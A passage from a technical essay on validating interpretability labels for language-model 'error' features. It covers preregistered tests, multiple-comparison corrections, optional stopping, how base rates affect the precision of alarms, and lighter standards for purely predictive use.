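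Repeated narrowing has a cost too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation hard to vary if no small edit improves this quantity:

log(accuracy) − complexity

Here accuracy is the probability that the explanation gives to the observed data. Each exception in "Arithmetic error, except in multiplication, except in numbers written as words" improves the fit but adds complexity. There is no agreed way to measure the complexity of a verbal label, so the formula is only a guide, but it gives readers a reason to be suspicious of a label with four exceptions.

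### Fixing the tests in advance

Passing a threshold is weak evidence for a label if the researcher chose the threshold after seeing the result. In its case study, Mechanistic Validity criticises autoencoder research for setting thresholds this way and for not stating in advance what would refute a label. Fixing rules beforehand is practical, since Subhnil and colleagues and Bulut both did so before seeing their main results. For an error feature, the researcher should write down before testing what counts as an error, how to divide the data, where in each step to read the feature, what activation counts as firing, and how the label would change if each test failed.

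Suppose a useless latent has a 5% chance of passing one analysis. If the researcher can choose afterwards among eight independent versions of that analysis, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%.

Requiring a feature to pass every test can reject good features. In the *Verdicts* scheme, a claim must meet all the conditions for a level at once. A good latent with an 80% chance of passing each of eight independent tests would pass all of them only 0.8⁸ = 17% of the time. Larger samples help, and so does allowing inconclusive results. A test should count as failed only if the whole confidence interval lies below the pass mark. If the interval includes the mark, the result is inconclusive, and the researcher should use the weaker label until there are more data.

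### Searching thousands of latents

A researcher who searches a whole dictionary runs far more tests. At the usual 5% threshold, 16,000 latents with no relation to error would produce about 800 false positives. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.000003. To pass, a latent would then need an AUROC of about 0.69 with 100 right and 100 wrong solutions, or 0.56 with 1,000 of each.

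Bonferroni guards against even one false discovery, which is stricter than most searches require. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false discoveries, q. It uses p-values, where a latent's p-value is the chance that a useless latent would do at least as well. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

pₖ ≤ k × q / m

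The first k latents count as discoveries. With m = 16,000 and q = 0.1, the fortieth-smallest p-value must be at most 0.00025 for a list of 40. If nearly all the latents are useless, about four will have p-values that low by chance, which is a tenth of the list. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of correlated ones.

Neither correction removes rival explanations. If wrong solutions are longer, a latent that tracks length will separate them from right ones, so it will have a tiny p-value that shrinks further with more data. The simplest approach is to search for latents on one set of problems, pick ten candidates, and run the full series of tests on a new set, correcting for ten comparisons.

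Researchers also tend to adjust their hypotheses as results come in. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) points out that ordinary fixed-sample estimates can then mislead, and proposes uncertainty estimates that remain valid whenever the researcher stops. Even with a single latent, testing after each of five equal batches of data and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

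Readers can judge a search only if the report gives the number of latents, layers and thresholds that the researcher tried, including the unsuccessful ones. Null results also need intervals. An interval of 0.48 to 0.52 for within-problem AUROC is good evidence that a latent has almost no signal, while an interval of 0.40 to 0.65 is inconclusive. Many null results are too small for their own paper, and Lan and colleagues want a shared platform where researchers can post them.

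### How many alarms are real

Even a correct label does not tell a user how far to trust a single alarm. Suppose 5% of steps contain an error, and a feature detects 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 10% of the correct steps. In 1,000 steps there are 50 errors, of which the feature flags 40. It also flags 95 of the 950 correct steps. Only 40 of the 135 alarms are real, or about 30%. In general,

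precision = (base rate × detection rate) / (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

The base rate is the share of steps with an error. If the scores are normally distributed with equal spread, this feature has an AUROC of 0.93, but its precision varies greatly with the base rate.

| Steps with an error | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 50% | 89% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 5% | 30% |
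| 1% | 7% |

A study on balanced data would therefore make the alarms look about three times as trustworthy as they are at a base rate of 5%. At that base rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1% for 80% of the alarms to be real. Mechanistic Validity gives a similar warning but exaggerates it. In its example, one case in twelve is positive, the AUROC is 0.9, and fewer than a tenth of the alarms are real. With that AUROC, so few alarms would be real only if the detector flagged about four-fifths of the negative cases.

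False alarms accumulate over a solution. If each correct step independently has a 10% chance of triggering one, a solution with twenty correct steps has an 88% chance of at least one false alarm. A rule that rejects any solution with an alarm would therefore reject most flawless solutions of that length.

Whether 30% precision is good enough depends on the use. It may be excellent for a company that rechecks flagged steps with a stronger model, because rechecking 13.5% of the steps finds 80% of the errors. But it is poor for a developer who penalises flagged steps in training, since more than two-thirds of the penalties fall on correct steps.

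A researcher who only wants to know how common errors are can correct for the false alarms:

share of errors = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the corrected error share is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.05, which matches the true share. But the correction needs the detection and false-alarm rates for the model being studied. If a new model makes just as many errors but has a false-alarm rate of 12%, the old rates would give an error share of 7.7%, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the new model reasons worse.

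### Lighter standards for prediction

A company that only wants to predict failure has a good case for skipping most of these tests. Under the Standards, a claim that a test predicts an outcome does not need evidence that the test covers a particular domain. The company can compare the feature's alarms with later outcomes on its own data, and stop using the feature if it no longer predicts them. Matched sums and tests for surprise would take time without changing the decision to keep or drop the feature.

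One objection to labels based on prediction is that other people reuse them as explanations. A label of two or three words can appear on a public site such as Neuronpedia without the study behind it, and a reader may take "arithmetic error" as the reason a model went wrong. Researchers can even move from prediction to explanation within one paper, as Yuan and colleagues did when they concluded from a predictive probe that models detect their own errors. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) warns that people may extend interpretations beyond their evidence, particularly when they treat a mechanism in a model as a mechanism in the outside world.

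Under the Standards, developers should warn against likely interpretations they have not tested, and anyone who interprets the scores in a new way has to justify it. This works less well for features, because people who see the label may never see a warning in a paper's appendix. The objection is therefore a good reason to require a modest name, but not to require every test. "Failure score" or "predicts wrong answers" is accurate for the company's purpose and much harder to mistake for an explanation.

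Claiming only that a feature predicts errors still requires some evidence. The feature should beat a baseline that uses only the question, since otherwise the company could send hard questions to the stronger model before paying for a first attempt. The company also needs separate evidence that acting on the score helps. In an example from the Standards, a school district turns away children who score low on a kindergarten readiness test. The test may correctly predict who will struggle in kindergarten, yet those children might gain the most from attending. Similarly, a feature may correctly predict which solutions are wrong even though the stronger model cannot solve those problems either.
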